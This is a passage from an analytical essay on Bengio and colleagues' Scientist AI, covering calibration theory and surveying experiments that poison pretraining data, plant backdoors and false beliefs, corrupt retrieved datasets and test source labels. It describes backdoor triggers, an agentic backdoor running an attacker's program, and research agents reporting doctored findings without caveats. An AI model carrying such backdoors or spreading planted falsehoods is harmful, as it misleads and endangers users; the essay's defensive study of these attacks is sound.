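Bengio and colleagues are particularly worried about confident falsehoods, so they require more than average calibration. They define a property called epistemic caution using a tolerance ρ. The predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. If ρ is 8%, for example, an estimate of 3% is a failure when the posterior is 9%. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

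The proof is short. On any failed query, the predictor and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2, which is 4 points in the example. The team assumes that the share of queries on which the two differ by more than some margin goes to zero during training, even as the margin itself shrinks to zero. Once the margin is below 4 points, every failure is among those queries, so the share of failures goes to zero too. The proof is correct, but it adds little to the assumption, which already states that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

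Bengio and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers a distribution of queries, not every query. At any finite stage of training, the predictor may be overconfident about rare questions, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when first tested under new conditions. This limitation is more serious when there is an attacker. In the proof, the distribution of queries stays fixed as training continues, but an attacker can study the finished network and then choose what to ask. If more training cuts the share of failures from one in a thousand to one in a million, ordinary users will see far fewer errors. It won't protect against an attacker who can still find the failures, although finding them may become impractical.

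Epistemic caution is also relative to the posterior. With the complete sleeping-pill file, the posterior probability of harm is 9.5%, so an estimate of 2.4% would be a failure at a tolerance of 8%. After the staff delete the two harmful reports, the posterior drops to 2.4%, and the same estimate is no longer a failure. The team suggests wider confidence intervals for safety-critical uses, but these would help here only if they were wide enough to cover the effect of the deletions as well as ordinary approximation error.

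### Sentences about the predictor's own probability

The opponent in Oakes's proof needs control over events, but a question can create the same problem by referring to its own answer. One example is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the predictor gives it a probability below 0.5, the sentence is true and the probability should have been 1. If the predictor gives it 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and the probability should have been 0.

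In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) deal with such sentences as part of a wider theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Their algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone can prove or disprove them, and revises them each day as a slow deductive process produces theorems. They treat the probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 40% means that traders can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. The amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price.

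Garrabrant and colleagues express the paradox as a sequence of sentences, one for each day n: "on day n, the probability of this sentence is below 0.5". If the prices stayed at 40 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares for 40 cents and collecting a dollar. If the prices stayed at 60 cents, every sentence would be false, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares. They proved that the probability on day n approaches 0.5 as n grows, getting so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.5 it will fall on.

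The same happens at other thresholds. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the theory, illustrates this with a brain scanner that reads a person's beliefs. Suppose the claim is that the scanner will find the person less than 80% confident in that same claim. Their confidence should then be so close to 80% that they can't be sure whether the scanner will find it below 80%, but they should think it about 80% likely that it will.

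A logical inductor is calibrated on these sentences in a limited sense. Among sentences it assigns a probability near 80%, if the long-run frequency of truth converges, it converges to about 80%. If the frequency never converges, it still keeps returning to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no efficient test can find a predictable bias in the probabilities where these frequencies converge. But the weight a test gives each sentence must vary continuously with the sentence's probability, much as in smooth calibration. Someone with enough computing power to calculate the exact probability on day n would know whether it was below 0.5, and so whether the sentence was true.

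Even correct probabilities can look badly calibrated for a long time. In one of their examples, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on whether a digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digit, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences the algorithm rated at 50% will have been true. A rival who chose when to publish this record could make a good forecaster look incompetent. The problem disappears on suitably spaced sentences, where the algorithm can learn earlier answers before setting the next probability.

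Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because its guarantees apply only in the long run and may take a very long time to take effect. The guarantees also depend on the deductive process producing genuine theorems. An attacker able to insert false ones could decide which trades paid off.

Scientist AI avoids the most direct form of the paradox. In its formal language, statements about released answers come in levels, and each can mention only queries from lower levels, so none can mention itself. The paradox can still arise through events. Suppose someone wires a lamp to turn on exactly when the released probability that it will turn on is below 50%. No answer meets Bengio and colleagues' consistency condition for released answers. The closest is 50%, but the lamp then stays off, so the forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

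### Stronger versions of calibration

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated both overall and within each of many possibly overlapping groups, such as replies about overdoses, replies to teenagers and replies in French. This rules out the guardrail that rates everything at 3%, if someone included overdoses as a group. Dawid's theorem similarly lets a tester select almost any set of days, but it describes only what the forecaster expects. Defensive forecasting can guarantee results for a fixed list of groups by adding a feature for each one.

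Perdomo and Recht use a different kind of forecast to show why groups matter. Suppose a company wants an upper limit on the level of a drug in a user's blood that holds 90% of the time. A forecaster can answer "infinity" nine times out of ten and "minus infinity" otherwise. This gives the right coverage overall without using any data, but each answer is useless. Requiring the right coverage within groups defined by both the case and the forecast rules this out.

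Small groups get little protection, however. Suppose each reply belongs to at most four groups, and the designers want only the average forecast in each group to match the frequency of harm. With one feature per group, M is 2, so after 10,000 forecasts the total error in any group is at most 2 × √10,000, or 200. This limits the average error to 4 percentage points for a group of 5,000 replies and 40 points for the 500 replies about overdoses. For a drug that comes up ten times, there is effectively no limit. Multicalibration therefore helps against attacks on large groups that the designers listed in advance, but not against an attack on a single rare question.

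Outcome indistinguishability requires that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes generated by tossing coins with the forecast probabilities. Each test is a calculation that uses the case, the forecast and the outcome, such as the average loss from decisions based on the forecasts. Perdomo and Recht prove that defensive forecasting achieves this for any test whose dependence on the outcome can be written as a fixed weighted sum of the features in Φ. Defensive forecasting can therefore expose an attack that makes a particular kind of decision lead to greater losses than the forecasts imply, if the designers included a test for it.

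A guardrail's sharp 5% threshold violates the requirement that the features vary continuously with the forecast. The company could instead lower the probability of release gradually, from 100% at an estimate of 4% to zero at 6%. The guarantee would then apply to the expected harm from release, but only if attackers had to act before learning whether the guardrail had released the reply. These tests also take their outcomes from the log, so they would not reveal the 200 injuries that staff recorded as harmless.

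Calibration under performativity means that a forecast matches the frequency of the event after people have reacted to the forecast. Of the startups that receive a published forecast of 70%, about 70% should succeed. Checking for this would expose an attacker who used false records to produce a forecast that doesn't come true. But it doesn't help choose between self-consistent forecasts. In Heitzig's startup example, an oracle that always announced 10% and one that always announced 90% would both be calibrated, so the check would miss an early backer who tampered with the choice between the two forecasts.

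## Experiments that corrupt what language models learn or retrieve

The theorems about corrupted data and calibration describe idealised learners. Experiments on working systems have mostly used language models, which are imperfect stand-ins for Scientist AI. A language model's probabilities reflect how likely someone is to write a sentence, not how likely the sentence is to be true. Developers also usually train these models further to be helpful assistants, and LawZero argues that training a model to please people gives it a stake in the effects of its answers.

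Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations and rewarding preferred answers. A base model is closer to a pure predictor because it has not been rewarded for pleasing people, but it learns from raw text without source labels.

### Poisoned pretraining text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure whether poison in pretraining text survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and poisoned 0.1% of the text. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model prefer one product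 to another or get a factual comparison wrong.

All the planted behaviours except harmful compliance survived post-training. Some models responded to the trigger with gibberish every time, and this backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. A 7-billion-parameter model answered that California was larger than Texas. False comparisons like this are the most relevant result for a predictor, because they affect anyone who asks about the subject.

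In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million.

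Producing gibberish is a very narrow behaviour, since it involves no false claim and requires no planning. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it slowly declined when training continued on clean text. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

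The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents can be enough doesn't contradict the Kearns–Li limit, which is a share of the data. That limit applies when the poison has to offset clean records about the same cases. An invented trigger never occurs in clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicts the poison.

Preferences between well-known companies are harder to manipulate because clean text discusses those companies too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in this rate relative to a clean model,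 in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations. The token counts are calculated from the reported poisoning rates and training lengths.

| Parameters | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
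| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

The larger model was trained on 11 times as much text, but a similar number of poisoned tokens shifted both base models' preferences by a similar amount. This suggests that for preferences too, the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data, at least in models this small.

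Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models, which is reassuring for assistants. A pure predictor isn't instruction-tuned, so the base-model figures are the relevant ones. They may exaggerate the difference tuning makes, because Graf and colleagues tested base models in the same format as the poisoned text and tuned models in a chat format. A base model that predicts more praise of Boeing also accurately reflects the text it was trained on. Contextualization is supposed to let a predictor learn that people praise Boeing without concluding that Boeing's planes are better.

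Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, which was to run an attacker's program when a user's request contained a certain kind of ordinary file path. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the request contained such a path, the largest agent issued the command to run the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without such a path, the agents almost never issued the command.

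A rare string planted in material the agent read was much less effective, with a success rate of 10.5% in the largest model. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained, so training a model to take a specific harmful action seems to require much more poison than training it to produce gibberish. The attack also rarely worked on the base models, because they had not learned the format the agents use. These results mainly concern agents, since a pure predictor does not run commands.

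Poisoned data can also make a model worse at prediction in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* using perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. They found that its relative increase is approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a depend on the model and the length of training.

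Halder and colleagues proved that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, the exponent a should normally be 2, so cutting the poison tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so something in the training violates those conditions. They reproduced fractional exponents in a simplified regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. If q measures how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of dimensions grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage only about threefold or tenfold, respectively. If real predictors behave like this, removing most of the poison would help less than an exponent of 2 implies.

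### Planted false beliefs

An experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 resembles the chatbot company's problem. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 false articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, adds that popular open-source benchmarks could not identify the poisoned models. The chatbot company could therefore buy a poisoned model that scores very well on these tests.

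Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the links between them. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. It relies on the graph as a separate source, so it would be less useful for a new drug that the graph doesn't yet cover.

A model that repeats a false claim may only be imitating the text that contained it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted facts affect a model's other answers and persist when the model is challenged. For each of 24 false facts of varying plausibility, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter assistant, on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

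The models applied most of these facts without being asked about them directly. For example, a model could use the false baking temperature when writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the planted beliefs survived both when researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, and when another model pointed out contradictions over four rounds of debate.

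Models learned blatant falsehoods less robustly. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Measurements of the model's internal activity could also distinguish such claims from real knowledge.

This partly supports LawZero's flat-Earth argument, since a claim that conflicts with much of what a model has learned is hard to plant firmly. The false belief that a new sleeping pill is safe with alcohol would conflict with much less. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking related questions and looking for contradictions, which would probably expose the false law of gravity more easily than the false belief about the pill.

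Slocum and colleagues trained an assistant model on a far higher concentration of poisoned documents than a pretraining attacker could supply. But they trained it with ordinary next-token prediction, so planting a belief doesn't require rewards for pleasing people. Their results don't show how a predictor trained on contextualized data would respond to the same documents.

### Harmless-looking data

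Someone reading the poisoned documents in the experiments above could in principle notice the false claim or strange behaviour. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes came to favour cats too.

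*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, whose size is set by a number called its rank. In open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They could not check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method.

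The effect also depended on whether the conversation began with the system prompt used in training. An unmodified Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After learning from a wolf-loving teacher at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched on the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect returned for the preferences they tested, so the word had become something like an accidental trigger.

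A Scientist AI predictor trained from scratch would probably not be vulnerable to this form of subliminal learning, but a guardrail that the chatbot company made by fine-tuning an existing model with LoRA might be, particularly if it was trained on data that another model generated.

An attacker can also create conditional behaviour deliberately without showing it in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens to make models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training text. Benchmark performance did not suffer. The researchers wanted to help data owners prove that someone had trained on their data. Their models learned by prediction alone, so a pure predictor could be vulnerable to a similar method. Labelling the source of each record would not reveal the secret, because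 no record contains it.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Training text can also influence a model by describing what AI systems do. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training models on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to behave that way. LawZero expects contextualization to prevent this, because the predictor would learn that someone described an AI that lies, rather than learn to lie itself.

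Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison: sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. With the file-path trigger, the prose produced the 92.7% success rate in the largest agent, while the sample conversations produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a model's habit of response but doesn't correct its knowledge of what a situation calls for.

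Contextualization might help here by recording the rule as a claim in someone's notes. The result still falls well short of planting a goal, because the agents learned to issue one fixed command in one kind of situation. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the method works for actions that adapt to circumstances. The experiment also doesn't show that descriptions of scheming AI systems would give a pure predictor hidden aims, because post-training had already turned these models into agents.

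### How much filtering helps

Developers filter out much of the web text they collect before training on it. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would survive this filtering if someone posted it in public comments. They inserted such comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that poison could reach the training data through about 0.13% of all pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

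The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but they also removed all but 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments. They selected for general page quality, and the poison itself had little effect on which pages they removed. Rewriting the text with a language model was more selective. It removed the poison from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. A clearly written falsehood looks like good training text, so rewriting may preserve the kind of poison that would matter most to a predictor.

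In the same study, attackers could not use automated web advertisements to get text into the training data, because the ads' content didn't appear in the extracted text. Other pipelines may let through more or less than Dolma 3's. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Both measures require knowing where text came from, as would contextualization.

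### Corruption at question time

Some experiments leave the training data clean and corrupt the documents a system looks up. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. The attacker needs few documents because the system reads them just before it answers.

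Models tend to hold false beliefs less firmly when the information is supplied this way. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a model use a false fact in its work, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by training a model to accept any facts in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the beliefs in longer conversations more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

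An automated system may never face a challenge, though. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested three AI systems that can do research on their own: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). They altered real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety, and added misleading descriptions. They then gave the systems access to the altered datasets through private repositories that looked public. They asked the systems to research a topic and never mentioned a dataset.

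Across 450 runs, the systems retrieved the altered data 84% of the time. The final report presented the false finding without any caveat in 49.56% of runs (62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex), and the systems flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Data altered to refute a hypothesis worked about as well as data altered to exaggerate it. Asking for a more critical analysis made the attack less successful but didn't improve detection. When the systems found both versions of a dataset, they sometimes questioned the methods behind the genuine one.

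Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in another 450 runs, a third of which had no defence. Telling the systems to act as rigorous, honest scientists reduced full success to 16.67%. Adding an audit of where the data came from reduced it to zero, and the systems detected the manipulation in 77.33% of runs. The audit looked for papers that cited the dataset, signs that other people had used it, statistical anomalies and conflicts with related datasets, and it included a warning about possible poisoning. Conflicts with other datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values, best predicted a high-risk rating.

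These rates probably overstate how well the audit works. Every run had an altered dataset available, so the rates don't measure how often the audit would reject unaltered data. An attacker who knew about the checks could also avoid impossible values. Conflicts with other datasets would be harder to avoid, unless the attacker altered those too or chose a subject with no other data.

The systems in this study were agents, and some of their failures, such as choosing a poor dataset from a search, may not carry over to a pure predictor. But the attack contained no hidden instructions, so ignoring commands in text would not be enough to protect a predictor. Like the research systems, it would need to compare the numbers with other data to judge whether they were genuine.

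Corruption at question time is easier to repair because operators can remove the dataset and ask again, whereas corruption during training may require retraining. The difference shrinks if people publish the corrupted answers and developers later train models on them. Gyevnár and colleagues warn that honest scientists could spread an attacker's conclusion as apparently independent findings. These reports would come from different authors with no reason to lie, so a contextualized predictor later trained on them would have to trace them all to the same dataset to discount their agreement.

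## Experiments on source labels and stated confidence

To discount several reports that rest on one doctored dataset, a predictor must use its source labels and reflect the resulting doubt in its probabilities. Contextualization supplies the labels, but a trained network may ignore them. Experiments on language models have tested several related kinds of label, with mixed results.

### Learning which source to believe

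A label can affect learning even if it starts out meaningless. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of their names with random aliases. Separate records, called definitions, stated whom an alias referred to. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which I will call A and B. Definitions marked A always agreed with the answers, and definitions marked B never did. For example, a B definition might identify an alias as Socrates when the answers placed that person in the UK.

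The researchers then trained the model on new definitions only, covering about 320 people for each string. The model learned more from the definitions marked A, although nothing in this second stage rewarded it for doing so. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases and strings. It also appeared in other model families and grew with model size. A tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version of the effect, so the effect doesn't depend on what a model learned from ordinary web text.

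This is encouraging for contextualization, but other results from the same experiments are less so:

- The model absorbed some of the B definitions too, despite their perfect record of being wrong.
- When A was right 95% of the time and B was wrong 95% of the time, the model learned A's false definitions better than B's true ones, even though the answers in the training data contradicted A's. An attacker could therefore build up a good record, or buy a website that has one, before lying.
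- On a test that asked directly for the person's name, definitions with a string the model had never seen before did better than those marked A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, A did better.

The team also tested whether a simple classifier could identify, from the model's internal activity, which string had accompanied a definition. In the standard word order, it could not. The model had probably absorbed the two kinds of definition differently during training, rather than looking up the source when it answered. This could be a problem if someone asks a predictor, "Given that the manufacturer secretly ran this website, is the sleeping pill safe with alcohol?" An exact posterior would discount everything the website said, but a network that had already blended the website's claims into its general knowledge might be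 unable to identify which ones to discount.

### Documents marked false

Explicit warnings had surprisingly little effect in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, who planted false facts in an assistant model by training it on generated documents. In one variation, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified the false claims. Both notices weakened belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked, the model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy. It either did not use this ability during training or used it and learned the claims anyway.

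Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and training instilled the false facts in the model about equally well in each case. Clear, consistent repetition of the claim mattered more than the apparent authority of the sources. Training instilled the false facts at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

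One intervention that did work was to train the model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted those facts. They suggest that the training had changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers. The instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation.

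These results seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but String A came with thousands of answers that showed it was reliable, while the warnings came with no such evidence. The model could also predict the rest of each document well without the warnings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar when they marked definitions with "is" or "is not" and left out the answers. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person had lived. A network probably learns to use a label only if the label helps with prediction.

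Contextualization involves more than adding a warning to a document. Slocum and colleagues trained their model only to reproduce text, whereas the Scientist AI predictor has to give "the pill is safe with alcohol" a separate probability from "a website said so". Their model had also learned from ordinary text and been tuned as an assistant before it saw any warnings. The experiments therefore cannot show how a predictor trained on contextualized data from the start would behave, but they do show that a model can learn a document's claims even when it is able to recognise the document as unreliable.

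Training can also give a label too much influence over a model's answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on documents that each followed a tagged statement of fact, usually a false one. The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning their source. On simple questions, this rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the rates might be lower for an attacker's own claims.

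The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but hardly ever when the trained model did. Scientist AI's factual syntax is meant to carry even more authority than this tag. If a forged blood test entered the dataset as a fact, the network's internal activity might give auditors no sign of a problem.

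### Source labels in pretraining

Several teams have added labels to ordinary pretraining text to make learning more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's web address before its text matched the average test performance of a standard model after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Labels giving a page's topic or quality did not noticeably reduce the amount of training text needed. However, *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores could reduce it as much as web addresses did if they were fine-grained enough, and that combining the two brought no further reduction.

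*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that short topic descriptions written by another model worked about as well as web addresses. This is a reason to doubt that models use addresses to tell good sources from bad ones. The labels might lead a model to learn more from useful pages, or they might only help it organise the text, without distinguishing better pages from worse ones. These studies measured general performance, so they do not show whether a model would resist a false claim from a disreputable address.

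Training with source labels can also hurt a model's performance when the labels are missing at question time. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages with known grammars, in which models trained with labels did better on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. The models had become worse at inferring a text's hidden structure from limited context. A question in Scientist AI's factual syntax has no source label, so short questions could suffer from a similar weakness, though they might not, because the predictor is trained differently.

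### Labels at question time

Models respond to sources named in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting information from invented sources of different types, and found that the models ranked the types in a highly consistent order of credibility. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, and a model may fail to apply a correct one. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) highlights this distinction in earlier work.

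*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) isolates the second failure by stating the source's reliability in the prompt. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions with four options after reading which option a predictor had chosen. The prompt said that the predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its choice should multiply the odds on that option, relative to any other, by

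r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r).

If a predictor is right half the time, its choice should triple the odds of that option. At 25% accuracy it does no better than guessing, so its choice should change nothing, and at 0% its choice should rule the option out. Yet both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's choice at 25% and even at 0%.

For a guardrail, this would mean that a manufacturer's leaflet could lower the harm estimate even if a label correctly described the manufacturer as a worthless source. The language models Gemma and Qwen learned from unlabelled text, in which people mostly mention an answer because they think it is right. Contextualized training might avoid creating this habit, but these results don't show whether it would.

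### Testing contextualization itself

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on contextualization as LawZero defines it. LawZero acknowledges that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists what contextualization must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. It does suggest ways to test a trained predictor, illustrated here with the sleeping pill:

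- **Minimal pairs.** Testers change only whether a statement is factual or attributed. "The pill is safe with alcohol" and "a health website wrote that the pill is safe with alcohol" should get different probabilities if the website is unreliable.
- **Paraphrase and translation.** The factual statement should get the same probability in other words or in French.
- **Contradiction and entailment.** "The pill is safe with any amount of alcohol" cannot be more probable than "the pill is safe with one glass of wine".
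- **Unfamiliar domains.** Testers use factual wording for kinds of statement that the training data contain mostly as attributed claims, such as whether a user felt drowsy.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest reading the Explainer's proposed explanations and checking that they fit the predictor's answers to both kinds of question. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said the meaning of a factual statement might drift during training, and proposed comparing the predictor's interpretation with that of an ordinary language model.

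A poisoned predictor could pass all these tests, because it would apply a planted falsehood consistently. To test resistance to hostile data, researchers would have to plant a falsehood about a question whose correct answer they already know.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses a design that such a test could borrow. Each problem appears twice in the training data, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the total probability it gives to the correct answer and all the false ones. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 0.5, so a higher score means the model favours the correct answer.

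Comparing the correct answer with one false answer at a time would be misleading. If the errors were split evenly among five false answers, a model that only copied frequencies would give 0.5 to the truth and 0.1 to each error, so it would seem to prefer the truth in every comparison. Ordinary mistakes are scattered like this, but an attacker can repeat the same falsehood. The paper suggests that a model's usual preference for correct answers might fail when the errors are internally consistent. A fair test of contextualization should therefore include many sources repeating one false answer, because the result depends on whether the predictor accounts for possible coordination among them.

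The most informative experiment would train two identical networks from scratch, one on raw poisoned text and the other on a contextualized version of the same text, and then ask both about the planted claims. Bengio and colleagues suggest a comparison that fine-tunes a pretrained language model on contextualized data, which needs less compute. Success would be encouraging, but failure would be hard to interpret because it might result from the model's original training.

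### Changing the confidence but not the answer

A predictor can use source labels well and still state the wrong level of confidence. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can change how confident a language model appears without changing its top answer. Checking only whether the answers are right would not reveal the change.

Guardrails are particularly vulnerable to this kind of attack because they act on a probability. For example, deleting the two reports of harm from sleeping pills lowered the estimated probability of harm below the 5% threshold, although "no harm" was the more likely outcome both before and after the deletion.

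Bengio and colleagues define a confidence classifier that outputs "true" if a probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With cut-offs at 5% and 95%, the deletions would change the answer to "will this reply cause harm?" from "unknown" to "false". In his talk, Bengio argued that users could trust a confident answer from a well-trained predictor, even if it sometimes returned "unknown" for questions it could have worked out.

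Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio would have the predictor judge a statement about the posterior instead, such as "the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95". The prior and data determine whether such a statement is true. But after the deletions, the posterior probability of harm is below 5%, so a perfectly honest predictor would confidently say so.

### Prediction sets that allow for poisoned records

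Conformal prediction can correct misplaced confidence by using separate data with known outcomes. For each case, it produces a set of possible outcomes, and these sets contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, however poor the underlying predictor is. If 3% of replies cause harm, a 95% guarantee over all replies would be useless to the chatbot company, because always predicting "no harm" would be right 97% of the time. The company should instead require that the set include "harm" for at least 95% of harmful replies, and release a reply only if its set leaves "harm" out.

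Suppose the company has 299 verified harmful replies that it did not use in training. It ranks the guardrail's estimates for them and leaves "harm" out of a new reply's set only if the new estimate is below the 15th lowest. If the next harmful reply comes from the same source as the 299, its estimate is equally likely to fall in any of the 300 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 15, so that "harm" is left out of its set, is 15/300, or 5%.

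This works even if someone poisoned the guardrail's training data. If the poison cut every estimate to a quarter of its proper value, it would also cut the estimates for the 299 known cases, and the threshold would fall with them.

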